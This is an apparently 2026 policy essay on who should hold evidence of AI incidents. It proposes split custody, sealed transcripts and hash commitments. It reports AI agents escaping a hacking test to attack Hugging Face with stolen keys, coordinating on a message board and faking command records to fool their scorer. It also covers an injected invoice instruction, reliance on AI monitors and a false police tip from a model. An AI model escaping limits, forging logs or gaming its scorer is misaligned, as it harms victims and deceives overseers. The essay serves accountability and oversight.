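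Under this arrangement the developer keeps the detailed evidence and the agencies receive an account of it. Tamper-resistant logs may still omit sessions, and somebody has to read them. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that companies relied almost entirely on AI systems to monitor models under test, because researchers had too much data to read. Johnson reports that the agencies warned against relying on AI monitors alone, encouraged companies to let independent auditors assess their controls, and wanted executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

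Much of the detail has yet to be written. NIST listed evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for further work in a 2 November bulletin on its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The workshop took place in May, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion.

### GovAI's proposals and the European inquiries

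GovAI wants binding rules in place of voluntary practices. In its September brief, Zaheed Kara made seven recommendations to lawmakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to their source.
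5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which protect those who report from some legal consequences.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and make sure that other companies learn the lessons.

The rules on preserving data and tracing agents address the most serious weakness in the Hugging Face case. A victim or investigator needs both rules, because they have to trace the agent to find out which company has the transcripts, and that company must still have them when asked.

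Mandatory independent investigation would reduce the developer's control the most. Because OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry voluntarily, it could set the inquiry's limits. GovAI notes that the European regime does not require an independent investigation or require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry.

Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office nevertheless judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. In mid-October The Next Web reported that the Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. These steps seem to have been preliminary, because on 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month.

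The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, between the intrusion and these inquiries. The Commission can evaluate the models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A formal case could settle whether the Act covers internal tests and show how much of a developer's evidence a regulator can obtain when it doubts the company's summary.

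### Candid reports and lawsuits

A useful incident report records what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers already knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. An engineer who expects the report to be used in court may leave out the details that would most help other companies.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, which is the kind of remedy GovAI wants to pilot. Arnold and Llerena see a related problem with voluntary disclosure: companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. They suggest clear confidentiality rules and, in some cases, letting companies combine their reports and remove names. Matias and Zhang likewise argue that New York's law gives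 some actors a reason to avoid reporting, and they want to make reporting less burdensome.

The events after 21 July are the best argument for publication. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had gone public, and it found intrusions that two of the victims hadn't known about. A confidential report to a regulator might have prompted the same search, but only if the regulator had warned other developers, which California's law does not provide for. Arnold and Llerena also credit public discussion with much of the early analysis of the Hugging Face incident. Many of the best questions came from academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors.

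Other users also need the information. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, lists finding new risks, testing safety measures and pricing insurance among the uses of incident reports. Insurers cannot use the reports to set prices if only a government office may read them.

When publication is voluntary, harmoniousdiscourse argues, a company can publish the failures that make its models look impressive and withhold those that merely look careless. Some commentators suspected that OpenAI's account of the intrusion was partly advertising. That suspicion is hard to test, but it applies to any system where the company chooses what to reveal.

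Secrecy and protection from lawsuits are separate matters. A law could make a report public and still forbid plaintiffs to use it as evidence. It could also keep a report confidential but let a court order its disclosure. American aviation already combines published, anonymous accounts with a limited waiver of penalties.

The events of 2026 give little support for a broad safe harbour. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts without one. Fischer and Presta think companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack, because the main federal hacking law requires proof of intentional unauthorised access. Immunity would not have helped Anthropic notice the Philadelphia tip sooner, and OpenAI said it delayed in Australia because it wanted to finish an internal investigation. However, companies that stayed silent for fear of lawsuits would not appear in this evidence,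 which is a good reason to try GovAI's pilot before legislating more widely.

The scope of any safe harbour matters most to the people harmed. If it covered only the report, victims could still seek the underlying transcripts in court, but extending it to the transcripts could have denied Hugging Face the only evidence of why OpenAI's agents attacked it. Protection could also depend on prompt reporting, so that if a company took a month to email a public inbox, its report would be treated in court like any other document.

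## Which features of the 2020 case apply to AI records

For its users, an AI developer that keeps its own transcripts is closer to the central server of the 2020 dispute than to a phone in the decentralised design. It can look like a phone to a regulator, because it keeps the records and answers only the questions the regulator sends. But a phone held one person's encounters, while OpenAI held tens of billions of other people's conversations when newspaper publishers asked for a sample. The company could read them, and a thief or a court could get at all of them in one place. The 2020 case is therefore not a reason to leave every AI record with its developer.

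The table compares the two cases. The first five rows are rules that an AI scheme could borrow, and the other five are circumstances that helped the decentralised design succeed.

| Feature | Contact tracing in 2020 | AI records | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect only what the purpose needs | Phones exchanged random codes, and the Apple and Google framework barred location data | A developer can limit what it keeps of a conversation, but investigators can't say in advance which part of a transcript they will need | Applies in part |
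| Assume a central store will be reused | Singapore's police could demand data that people had given for tracing | Publishers obtained 20 million ChatGPT conversations for a copyright case | Applies |
| Publish the design | Outsiders could study the published protocols and find attacks on them | Companies can publish their rules on logging and access without publishing the logs | Applies |
| Plan measurement from the start | Swiss officials could not count warnings, and Singapore deleted the data it needed for an evaluation | Nobody outside the companies knows how many near misses occur, or how many test runs anyone searches for them | Applies |
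| Set a date for deletion | Phones deleted stored codes after two or three weeks | Anthropic took about two months to notice that a model had sent the police a false tip | Applies in part |
| The holder is the person at risk | A phone's owner guarded data about herself | A developer guards evidence about its own conduct | Does not apply |
| Many small holders | Millions of phones | A few companies | Does not apply |
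| One narrow output | A warning, or none | An explanation of something unexpected | Does not apply |
| The server can publish its data | Anyone could download patients' keys | Some findings would help attackers | Applies in part |
| A gatekeeper can impose the protocol | Apple and Google controlled what apps could do on a locked phone | Developers need no other company's permission to keep or delete a log | Does not apply |

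### Users' conversations

All five rules suit users' conversations. The user is in much the same position as the phone's owner, because the record describes her and a leak would harm her. The developer also knows beforehand that it needs the text to produce a reply and may need it to screen for abuse. Neither purpose requires keeping everyone's conversations permanently.

A chatbot has to receive a message to answer it, so the first rule can only limit what the company keeps afterwards. The 2025 order to preserve ChatGPT logs did not apply to customers with zero-retention agreements. Other users depended on OpenAI's lawyers to defend their privacy and on the judge's view of it.

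The publishers obtained a sample of at most 0.2% of the conversations OpenAI held. If OpenAI drew 0.2% at random, a person with 500 stored conversations had a 63% chance (1 − 0.998^500) of having at least one in the sample. Someone who used ChatGPT every day could reasonably assume that the publishers' lawyers had received something she wrote, even with her name removed.

To publish its design, the company would state how long it keeps each kind of text, who may read it and what prompts an employee to read a conversation. Critics could then look for weaknesses, as cryptographers did with the tracing protocols in April 2020. The company could reasonably withhold exactly how an abuse filter works, since publishing that would help people evade it.

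The rule on measurement means that early deletion loses less information. A company could count the conversations its filters flagged, the ones employees read, and the demands it received from outsiders, then delete the text and keep the totals. Britain's tracing app produced anonymous totals of this kind.

One drawback of deletion is that a family suing over a chatbot's advice may need a conversation that the company erased months earlier. The user could keep her own copy, as a contact-tracing phone keeps its own list of encounters, but the company may dispute a copy that only the plaintiff holds. If the company had deposited a fingerprint of the text before deleting it, the fingerprint would show whether the copy was genuine.

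### Other records need longer retention

Agent transcripts and the evidence behind test results are harder to minimise. An agent's log may contain a stranger's email or a customer's password that nobody needs for an investigation, and a developer can remove some of this automatically. But the stranger's email may also contain the sentence that misled the agent, so a developer that strips every outside document from its logs may delete the evidence of what caused the incident. When an investigator can't say which fields matter, the protection has to come from limiting who can read the log and for how long.

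A fixed deletion date also fails for these records if it comes too early. Anthropic's earliest intrusion went unnoticed for about three months. The deletion period for test runs should allow time to discover such incidents, and the countdown should stop when someone reports one. Otherwise a company could delay an investigation until the evidence was deleted. The exception needs its own end date, because a company or regulator could keep an investigation open to avoid deleting anything.

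Measurement matters more for incident records than it did for the apps. If one developer reports two near misses in a year and another reports twenty, the first may have safer models, or it may have searched fewer runs. Anthropic's figure of 141,006 runs lets readers judge how wide its search was, but few other disclosures include such a number. Collecting only incidents will make careful companies look worse than careless ones, so a reporting scheme should also collect the number of runs each company examined and how long each incident went unnoticed.

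### Evidence about its own holder

The decentralised design left information with the person it described because she had the strongest interest in protecting it. A developer also has a strong interest in protecting its incident records, but the people who need protection may be the ones asking to see them. For example, Hugging Face needed OpenAI's transcripts to learn why it had been a target, and withholding them would have protected OpenAI rather than Hugging Face.

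Contact tracing had a mild version of this conflict. An infected user held information that could help other people and had to decide whether to release it. Roughly half of infected app users in England and Wales and in Singapore did so. Many of the rest probably found the process awkward or never received a prompt, so perhaps only a few refused deliberately. Users had little to lose by sending their data, whereas a company that releases an incident record may face lawsuits, regulatory action and a fall in its share price.

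Companies sometimes publish damaging evidence. Anthropic, for example, disclosed intrusions that two of the victims had not noticed. But when a company publishes nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it searched and found nothing, never searched, or found something and kept quiet. This uncertainty is the main reason the precedent does not apply to evidence of a developer's conduct.

Because there are few leading AI companies, a regulator could send staff to every one, whereas no health authority could have inspected millions of phones. The companies could also adopt a common format far more easily than phone users could have. But having so few developers also makes a large breach easier. A few successful attacks on them would expose most of what people have told chatbots, while an intruder who wanted a whole country's encounters from a decentralised contact-tracing system had to break into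 phones one at a time.

Contact tracing in 2020 did not require the data on a phone to survive the loss of the phone, but incident evidence has to survive even when its holder would prefer to lose it. This is an argument for keeping a second copy with another holder. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of leaking a record in a given year and a separate 5% chance of losing or destroying it. With two independent holders, the chance of at least one leak rises to 9.75% (1 − 0.95²), while the chance of losing both copies falls to 0.25% (0.05²). The added risk of a leak matters more for an ordinary conversation, while the risk of loss matters more for the only transcript of an agent breaking into another company.

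A contact-tracing app had to answer one question, whether its user had been exposed, and each phone could work that out on its own. An investigation of an AI incident has a question that specific only after someone has read a transcript and worked out what to ask, as with the instruction hidden in an invoice.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A tracing server could publish patients' keys because they were of little use to anyone who had not recorded matching Bluetooth codes. The hotel in Vaudenay's example could misuse them, but it had to install a receiver first. In contrast, anyone with the skill to exploit a serious security flaw can use a description of it immediately.

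On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about flaws of this kind. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings, and withheld both their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

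The statement nevertheless included advice to move to the post-quantum standards. Both companies brought their own move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Ben's tracing app similarly warned him without naming Ana. A warning can leave out the dangerous detail if the remedy doesn't depend on it. But with EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's assistant, an outsider needed to know how the attack worked to judge whether the fix was adequate.

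Even here, secrecy left people unsure how worried to be. On 2 December three federal agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA issued its own notice that day describing the findings as a serious danger to the encryption of sensitive data. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. A hospital with hundreds of systems could not tell which to replace first, and bitcoin owners could not tell whether the mathematics behind its signatures was affected.

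Anthropic had handled earlier findings differently. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use, so the company could publish the details. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a specialist blog, explained how outsiders could check such results. The HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, so the finders could send the code to anyone who doubted it. The AES result was a subtler speed-up. A machine-checked proof could help, but experts still had to check that it proved the right theorem.

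Nobody outside a small circle could do this with the December findings, though the circle extended beyond the companies and the US government. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US government briefing, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. When a finding would help attackers, it is reasonable for several competent bodies to check it and for the public to receive their conclusion along with the advice.

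The reason for keeping the dates from the public is less clear. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, but outsiders cannot check this without the dates. The dates might reveal how capable a particular unreleased model was, which could be a good reason to withhold them for a while. A hash commitment would have partly solved this problem. Each company could have deposited the fingerprint of a dated report with an independent body when it notified the government. The fingerprint would later prove that the report existed by then, but not that the company had discovered the weaknesses only shortly before.

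The findings may also affect the tools for checking AI developers. Attestations and signed logs rely on digital signatures, and an auditor who doesn't know which algorithms are weak can't tell whether someone could forge those signatures. A developer that must keep incident evidence for five years should sign it with a post-quantum method now, because an old signature is reliable only if its algorithm is still secure when someone checks it.

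The Rupture Brief described this knowledge as becoming the "private holding" of two AI companies and the officials they consult. The officials too have a stake in it. The NSA protects American government communications and also intercepts foreign ones, so an unrepaired flaw in widely used encryption could be useful to it. In this case the agency urged people to stop using the affected methods. A future flaw might be easier to exploit quietly, and the affected method might be harder to replace. Neither the companies nor the public would have much say over what the agency did with that knowledge.

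### Who could impose a protocol

Apple could enforce its choice in 2020 because tracing apps needed permission to use Bluetooth while an iPhone was locked, and only Apple could grant it. An AI developer writes logs on computers it owns or rents, and no operating system prevents it from leaving something unrecorded. Several groups have some influence over developers, but none has both Apple's reach and its technical control.

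Cloud providers come closest, in technical terms, to the position Apple and Google held in 2020. They can see how much computing a customer uses, and they could make tamper-evident logs a condition of service. But Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so this condition would mainly affect their competitors. Apple and Google also had no tracing app of their own to protect in 2020, whereas Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models. They would be setting rules for evidence about their rivals while controlling the evidence about their own products.

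**Chip makers** build the enclaves and sign the attestations. They could make both standard on every new processor, which would help auditors establish what ran inside an enclave. But companies could still run their agents outside the enclave or fail to keep the results. Apple and Google could reach most existing phones with a software update, while a change to a chip's design takes effect only as companies buy new machines.

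Insurers could refuse to pay a claim if a company had deleted the relevant logs. Cyber insurers have begun adapting their policies as AI agents go rogue, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Refusing claims over deleted logs might work well for the thousands of businesses that deploy agents and want cover, but it would work less well for the largest developers, which may be able to bear their own losses.

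The developers could agree on a protocol most quickly, and they have cooperated before. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models (Bloomberg Law, *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025). In August 2026, they joined Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies in an open letter on AI-enabled cyberattacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic's joint statement on cryptography applied the same disclosure rule to both companies' findings.

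Developers also set access rules on their own. When OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, it decided to limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI needed nobody's consent, so it could do this in days and could also reverse the decision. Developers are well placed to agree on a log format because they know what their agents do, but they should not have the final word on how long they keep evidence against themselves or who may read it.

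**Governments** can compel unwilling companies to cooperate. The European Commission can restrict the sale of a model, much as Apple could keep an app from working, and both powers make access to a large market depend on following the rules. American agencies could require logs in their contracts with developers. These powers take longer to use than a software update and apply only within a government's borders, and a company may leave a market or dispute what a law covers. But a company can challenge a government's decision in court, which answers Soriano's complaint that nobody could contest Apple's. In a workable protocol, legislation would probably set the duties, developers would supply the format, and chip makers would supply the attestations.

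### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2020, opponents of central servers asked people to imagine what a government might do with the power a server gave it. A 2026 dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic gave some evidence of how a government can treat an AI company that refuses its demands. The dispute was about the use of Anthropic's models, not its incident records, so it is only indirectly relevant to who should hold such records.

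The department had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It wanted a new term that allowed all lawful uses. On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March he made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

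Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. The government had retreated from its main claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to models in military systems, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage when they had proposed treating the company as essential and kept negotiating with it afterwards.

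On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. The 2018 law behind this designation covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the law does not require a bad motive.

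The two rulings rest partly on different definitions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from much the same events. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's argument, which relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and the department had still awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The department acted only when the company refused a contract term.

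Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the 2018 law as aimed at deliberate subversion by deception. CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, quotes her warning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk by being willing and able to enforce restrictions the department finds unreasonable. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

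The White House task force later put Emil Michael, who wrote the four-page memorandum, in charge of designing the federal incident-reporting process. A company deciding how frankly to describe a failure would know that the person who designed the process had recently argued for excluding it or a competitor. It might also worry about the majority's definition of a supply-chain risk. If a developer reports that an agent caused harm and that the model has been retrained to refuse similar tasks, it describes a responsible repair but also shows that it can make the model refuse work a customer wants. It is unknown whether a court would treat such a report as evidence of a supply-chain risk, and the uncertainty alone could make reports less candid.

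Anthropic had a remedy that app developers lacked in 2020, because two courts reviewed the government's reasons. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case continued, even though Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A smaller company might have given in rather than risk such losses during the case.

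The California ruling also describes a case where the state already holds the records. The military version of Claude logs a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores or directly observe how the department uses the model. This keeps military secrets from a contractor, much as storing records of encounters on a person's phone kept them from a health ministry. But if officials used Claude to spy on Americans in breach of the contract, the department responsible would hold the evidence, so a government that uses AI has the same conflict of interest as a developer.

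### One public archive, for and against

The case for central custody is strongest if ordinary conversations are excluded. A public archive of transcripts, test results and logs from incidents and near misses would describe the conduct of a few companies rather than the private lives of a population, so the main objection of 2020, that a server would reveal who met whom, would hardly apply. The companies could no longer delete the evidence, delay access to it or choose which parts an investigator saw.

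The archive's staff could also compare cases that no single company can see together. Anthropic found its intrusions because OpenAI had published a report of its own, and a central body could have asked every developer to run the same search in the same week. It could also hold findings too dangerous to publish and arrange for independent experts to check them. If the two companies had found different parts of one cryptographic weakness, only someone with both reports could have combined them.

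There is also a democratic argument for a public archive. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* objects that Anthropic's position in the Pentagon dispute would let its unelected chief executive restrict what an elected government may do. This argument is stronger for incident records than for weapons. A company may have good reasons to refuse to build something, but letting it decide what the public's representatives can learn about a danger to the public is harder to justify. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) supports the government's position but accepts that national security should not end judicial review. A court-supervised public archive would fit that view.

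The strongest argument against a central archive starts with the risk of theft. The archive would hold every leading developer's access keys, along with details of unrepaired weaknesses and of how agents escaped their limits. Losing one company's files would be serious, but the combined archive would be among the most useful things a hostile intelligence service could steal, and in 2026 AI agents repeatedly showed that they could break into well-run organisations.

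Officials would also find other uses for the archive. Singapore's police could demand tracing data under a law that already existed. A defence ministry would want to see any report of an agent with unusual hacking skills, and a procurement office could use a company's admissions against it. If the archive ever took in users' conversations as supporting evidence, it would be far more dangerous than a record of who met whom, because a model can now search millions of private texts for any subject its operator chooses. Anthropic gave a similar reason for refusing to allow mass domestic surveillance, arguing that the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible.

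Companies that feared these uses would write less down. If an engineer decided not to record an observation, it would be missing from the archive, and investigators would know less than they might have learned from a confidential conversation with her.

These objections are strongest against an archive run by a body that buys AI, uses it in war or prosecutes its makers. They are weaker against a safety agency with none of those roles, and they do not justify letting a developer hold the only copy of evidence about itself. A statute could forbid the agency to pass records to the military or the police, although Singapore's ministers also promised that tracing data would be used only for contact tracing, overlooking a law that allowed other uses. Even a well-written statute would not remove the risk of theft, which would grow with each company that sent its records to the same archive.

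## One incident record divided among several custodians

Split custody divides one incident record among several bodies, each of which holds its part under its own access rules. It is meant to keep a developer from hiding evidence about itself and to avoid collecting everyone's secrets in one archive.

The Hugging Face intrusion provides a realistic example of an incident record to divide. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings of the three outside researchers to whom OpenAI gave access. About 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers worked from roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Hugging Face had its own server logs. The agents had used passwords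 and access keys belonging to users of several services.

No company or government uses the illustrative design below, and its time limits are rough guesses. It needs two bodies besides the companies: an evidence store, which keeps encrypted files it cannot open, and a safety agency, which investigates incidents but does not buy AI, use it in war or prosecute its makers.

| Part | Custodian | Who may open it, and when | How long it is kept | Fingerprint deposited on the first day |
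|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcripts | Developer, with a sealed copy at the evidence store | Safety agency, after a serious incident, if a second keyholder agrees | Five years, or until investigations and lawsuits end if that is later | Every transcript from the test runs concerned, to the agency |
| Victim's logs | Victim | Agency, once the victim reports; the developer sees only entries that help identify its agents | The same | The complete logs, to the agency |
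| Users' personal data | The company whose users they are | The user at any time; the agency, for a particular item it needs | 90 days after the company has warned the users and replaced their passwords | Each item removed from the transcripts, to the store |
| Attack details | Maker of the faulty software, and the civilian cybersecurity agency | Makers of affected products at once; other developers when a fix exists; the public 90 days later | Until publication | A dated description of each flaw, to the store |
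| Root-cause report | Safety agency | Both companies' boards and the regulator, on completion | Permanently | The developer's first written account of the cause, to the agency |
| Public summary | Safety agency, with a copy in a public database | Anyone, within 30 days of the first report | Permanently | The first notice to the victim, to the store |

Transcripts contain personal data because agents copy passwords and emails into their logs. Before sealing the second copy, the developer's software would replace each of these items with a numbered placeholder and send the item to the company whose user it concerns. Each item would have its own fingerprint, so an investigator could still check the rest of the log after that company deleted the item. If the agency suspected that a placeholder hid the sentence that misled an agent, it could request only that item.

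Under this design, the developer would keep the model, although investigators may need to run it again. OpenAI announced in July that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. It told Wijk and colleagues that even its own researchers could not query the model. The developer would therefore deposit a fingerprint of the model's weights and let investigators run the model on the developer's premises.

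Someone also has to decide which day counts as the first. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents in a hacking test, which were using an internal software server to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face 23 days later, on 20 July. In this design, the developer's first day would be 27 June, when staff knew that agents were using the server in unintended ways. A fingerprint takes almost no effort to produce, so a false alarm would do little harm.

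Ezell and colleagues also recommend keeping logs longer when agents work in riskier settings, even if nobody has reported an incident. Hacking tests are an obvious example of such a setting.

### Opening the sealed transcripts

The developer encrypts the second copy and splits the key into three shares, one each for itself, the safety agency and a judge. Any two shares recover the key. Suppose the key is 40. The developer picks a random number, say 7, and draws the line

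y = 40 + 7x

The shares are the heights of this line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 47, 54 and 61. The agency has 54 and the judge has 61, so together they can see that the line rises by 7 at each step. Going back two steps from 54 gives 40. The agency can't do this alone, because a line through a single point could start at any height. (Real keys are far longer, and the arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock.)

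The developer and the agency can open the transcripts together the same day, but if the developer refuses, the agency has to persuade the judge instead. Investigators would read the files on the store's machines and take no copies. A dishonest developer could seal a meaningless file or hand out false shares, so the agency and the judge should test a few randomly chosen files at the start by opening them.

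### A precedent for sealed evidence

Callisto, an American non-profit, has used a similar rule for evidence of sexual assault. In *Callisto*, Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018) describe a "matching escrow", where users enter details of an incident and the perpetrator's identity. (An escrow is something a third party holds until an agreed condition is met.) As Rajan explained in a summary of a conference talk, only a lawyer at Callisto can decrypt an entry, and only after another user has named the same person. The lawyer then contacts each user separately and can put them in touch with each other.

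In an earlier version for universities, users placed 30.1% of completed records in the escrow and reported 13.7% to their university, according to Callisto's report on the 2017–18 academic year. The New York Health Foundation gave similar figures. Of 280 records, users submitted 87 (31%) for matching and reported just over 30 (about 11%) to university officials. Callisto said that 15% of entries in a later two-year pilot produced a match, and that some matches were between people at different universities.

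Users were therefore about twice as likely to deposit a record under a condition as to report it. Some may have done both, and the figures can't show how many would have reported an assault without the escrow. Callisto's users also deposit evidence against someone else, whereas a developer would deposit evidence about itself. The results are a good reason to think a sealed record with a fixed trigger can work in practice, but not that developers would volunteer to use one.

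Matching could also help a victim find the right developer. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI found Hugging Face access keys among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those keys, and in its own investigation it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service. If both companies had deposited fingerprints of such keys and account names, the evidence store could have reported the match without access to either company's logs. In July this would have saved little time, because OpenAI had to find the files first. It would help more if a victim had good logs but did not know which developer to contact.

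### Four failures

**The developer leaves out an entry.** Wijk and colleagues had to test whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. They picked 100 random messages from the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

The safety agency could run the same test with the victim's logs, which the developer does not control. If 5% of the agents' actions were missing from the transcripts, a sample of 100 log entries would have a 99.4% chance of revealing the gap (1 − 0.95^100). If only 0.1% were missing, the chance would fall below 10%, so software should check all 17,000 events that Hugging Face recorded. Even a full check would miss an agent that helped plan the attack but never contacted Hugging Face's servers.

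False entries are a harder problem because the developer may not know about them. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had faked the record of a command, mostly to test ways of fooling the program that scored their work. An early fingerprint would preserve the fake record. Wijk and colleagues found small, obvious examples but could not rule out subtler ones. The victim's logs are again the best check because they record what reached its servers.

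**The government seeks the data for another purpose.** Within weeks of the intrusion, state officials wanted OpenAI's records to enforce the law. State Attorneys General (2026) asked the company to preserve everything related to the incident because the incident might have violated consumer protection and privacy laws. The coalition included 15 states, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

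Split custody would not have blocked these demands, because OpenAI would still have had its own copy. It should not have blocked them either, since consumer law exists partly to hold companies responsible for what their products do. The design is meant to stop a different kind of request, such as one from a defence department that wants to learn how the agents broke in. The store could hand over only encrypted files and the agency only its own share of the key, so the department would also need the judge's or the developer's share. It could still pressure the developer directly, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic over contract terms.

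**A custodian is breached.** METR (2026), which supplied two of the three outside researchers, described two near misses. In March attackers stole a key from a researcher's badly secured app and over three weeks used about $600,000 worth of access to public models. In May a different group probed METR's systems while a bug in its public transcript viewer left unpublished data open to anyone who found it. METR sorts its data into four levels of sensitivity, but someone had accidentally put transcripts from sensitive models in a database meant for less sensitive ones. METR believes nobody took them. The same kind of mistake could defeat this design if someone left a password in a transcript instead of replacing it with a placeholder.

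Encryption makes the second copy much safer than a readable one. Suppose again that each holder has an independent 5% chance of a breach in a given year. To read the sealed copy without breaking into the developer, a thief would have to break into the store, the agency and the judge's office. The chance of all three breaches is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. The overall chance of a leak would be about 5.01%, compared with 9.75% for two readable copies. The real figure would be higher, because a capable attacker might target all three at once.

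**The developer disputes the findings.** OpenAI could redact the outside researchers' report. As a safeguard, the researchers stated at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledging it. They reported that it had not, but one acknowledged redaction concerned how the main model had been trained and used. A report on root causes would need that information.

In this design, the agency decides what goes in the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving companies a chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. It also recommends sending the full report to boards and some regulators, and a redacted version to the public. The developer could have 14 days to respond, and the agency would publish any objection it rejected. If the developer still disagreed, a second team would examine the same files and use the fingerprints to confirm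 that nobody had changed them.

The second team should also use a different AI model. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

The table compares these outcomes with two simpler arrangements. Full central custody means a government hub like the one the Federation of American Scientists proposed, expanded to hold every developer's transcripts. Full developer custody is close to what existed in 2026. On 10 August a member of Congress asked OpenAI for its logs, and on 2 September Casar (2026) complained that the company's reply did not include them.

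| Failure | Split custody | Full central custody | Full developer custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer leaves out an entry | The agency can find gaps by checking the victim's logs, but misses agents that never reached the victim | The same check, plus comparison with incidents at other companies | Outsiders find the gap only if the developer lets them look or an employee speaks up |
| Government seeks the data for another purpose | The sealed copy needs two keyholders; the developer's copy is open to a court order | One order or change in the law could open every company's records | The developer can fight the demand or quietly give in |
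| Custodian is breached | A thief gets one part, though a breach of the developer still exposes the transcripts | A thief gets transcripts and attack details from every company | A thief gets everything one company holds |
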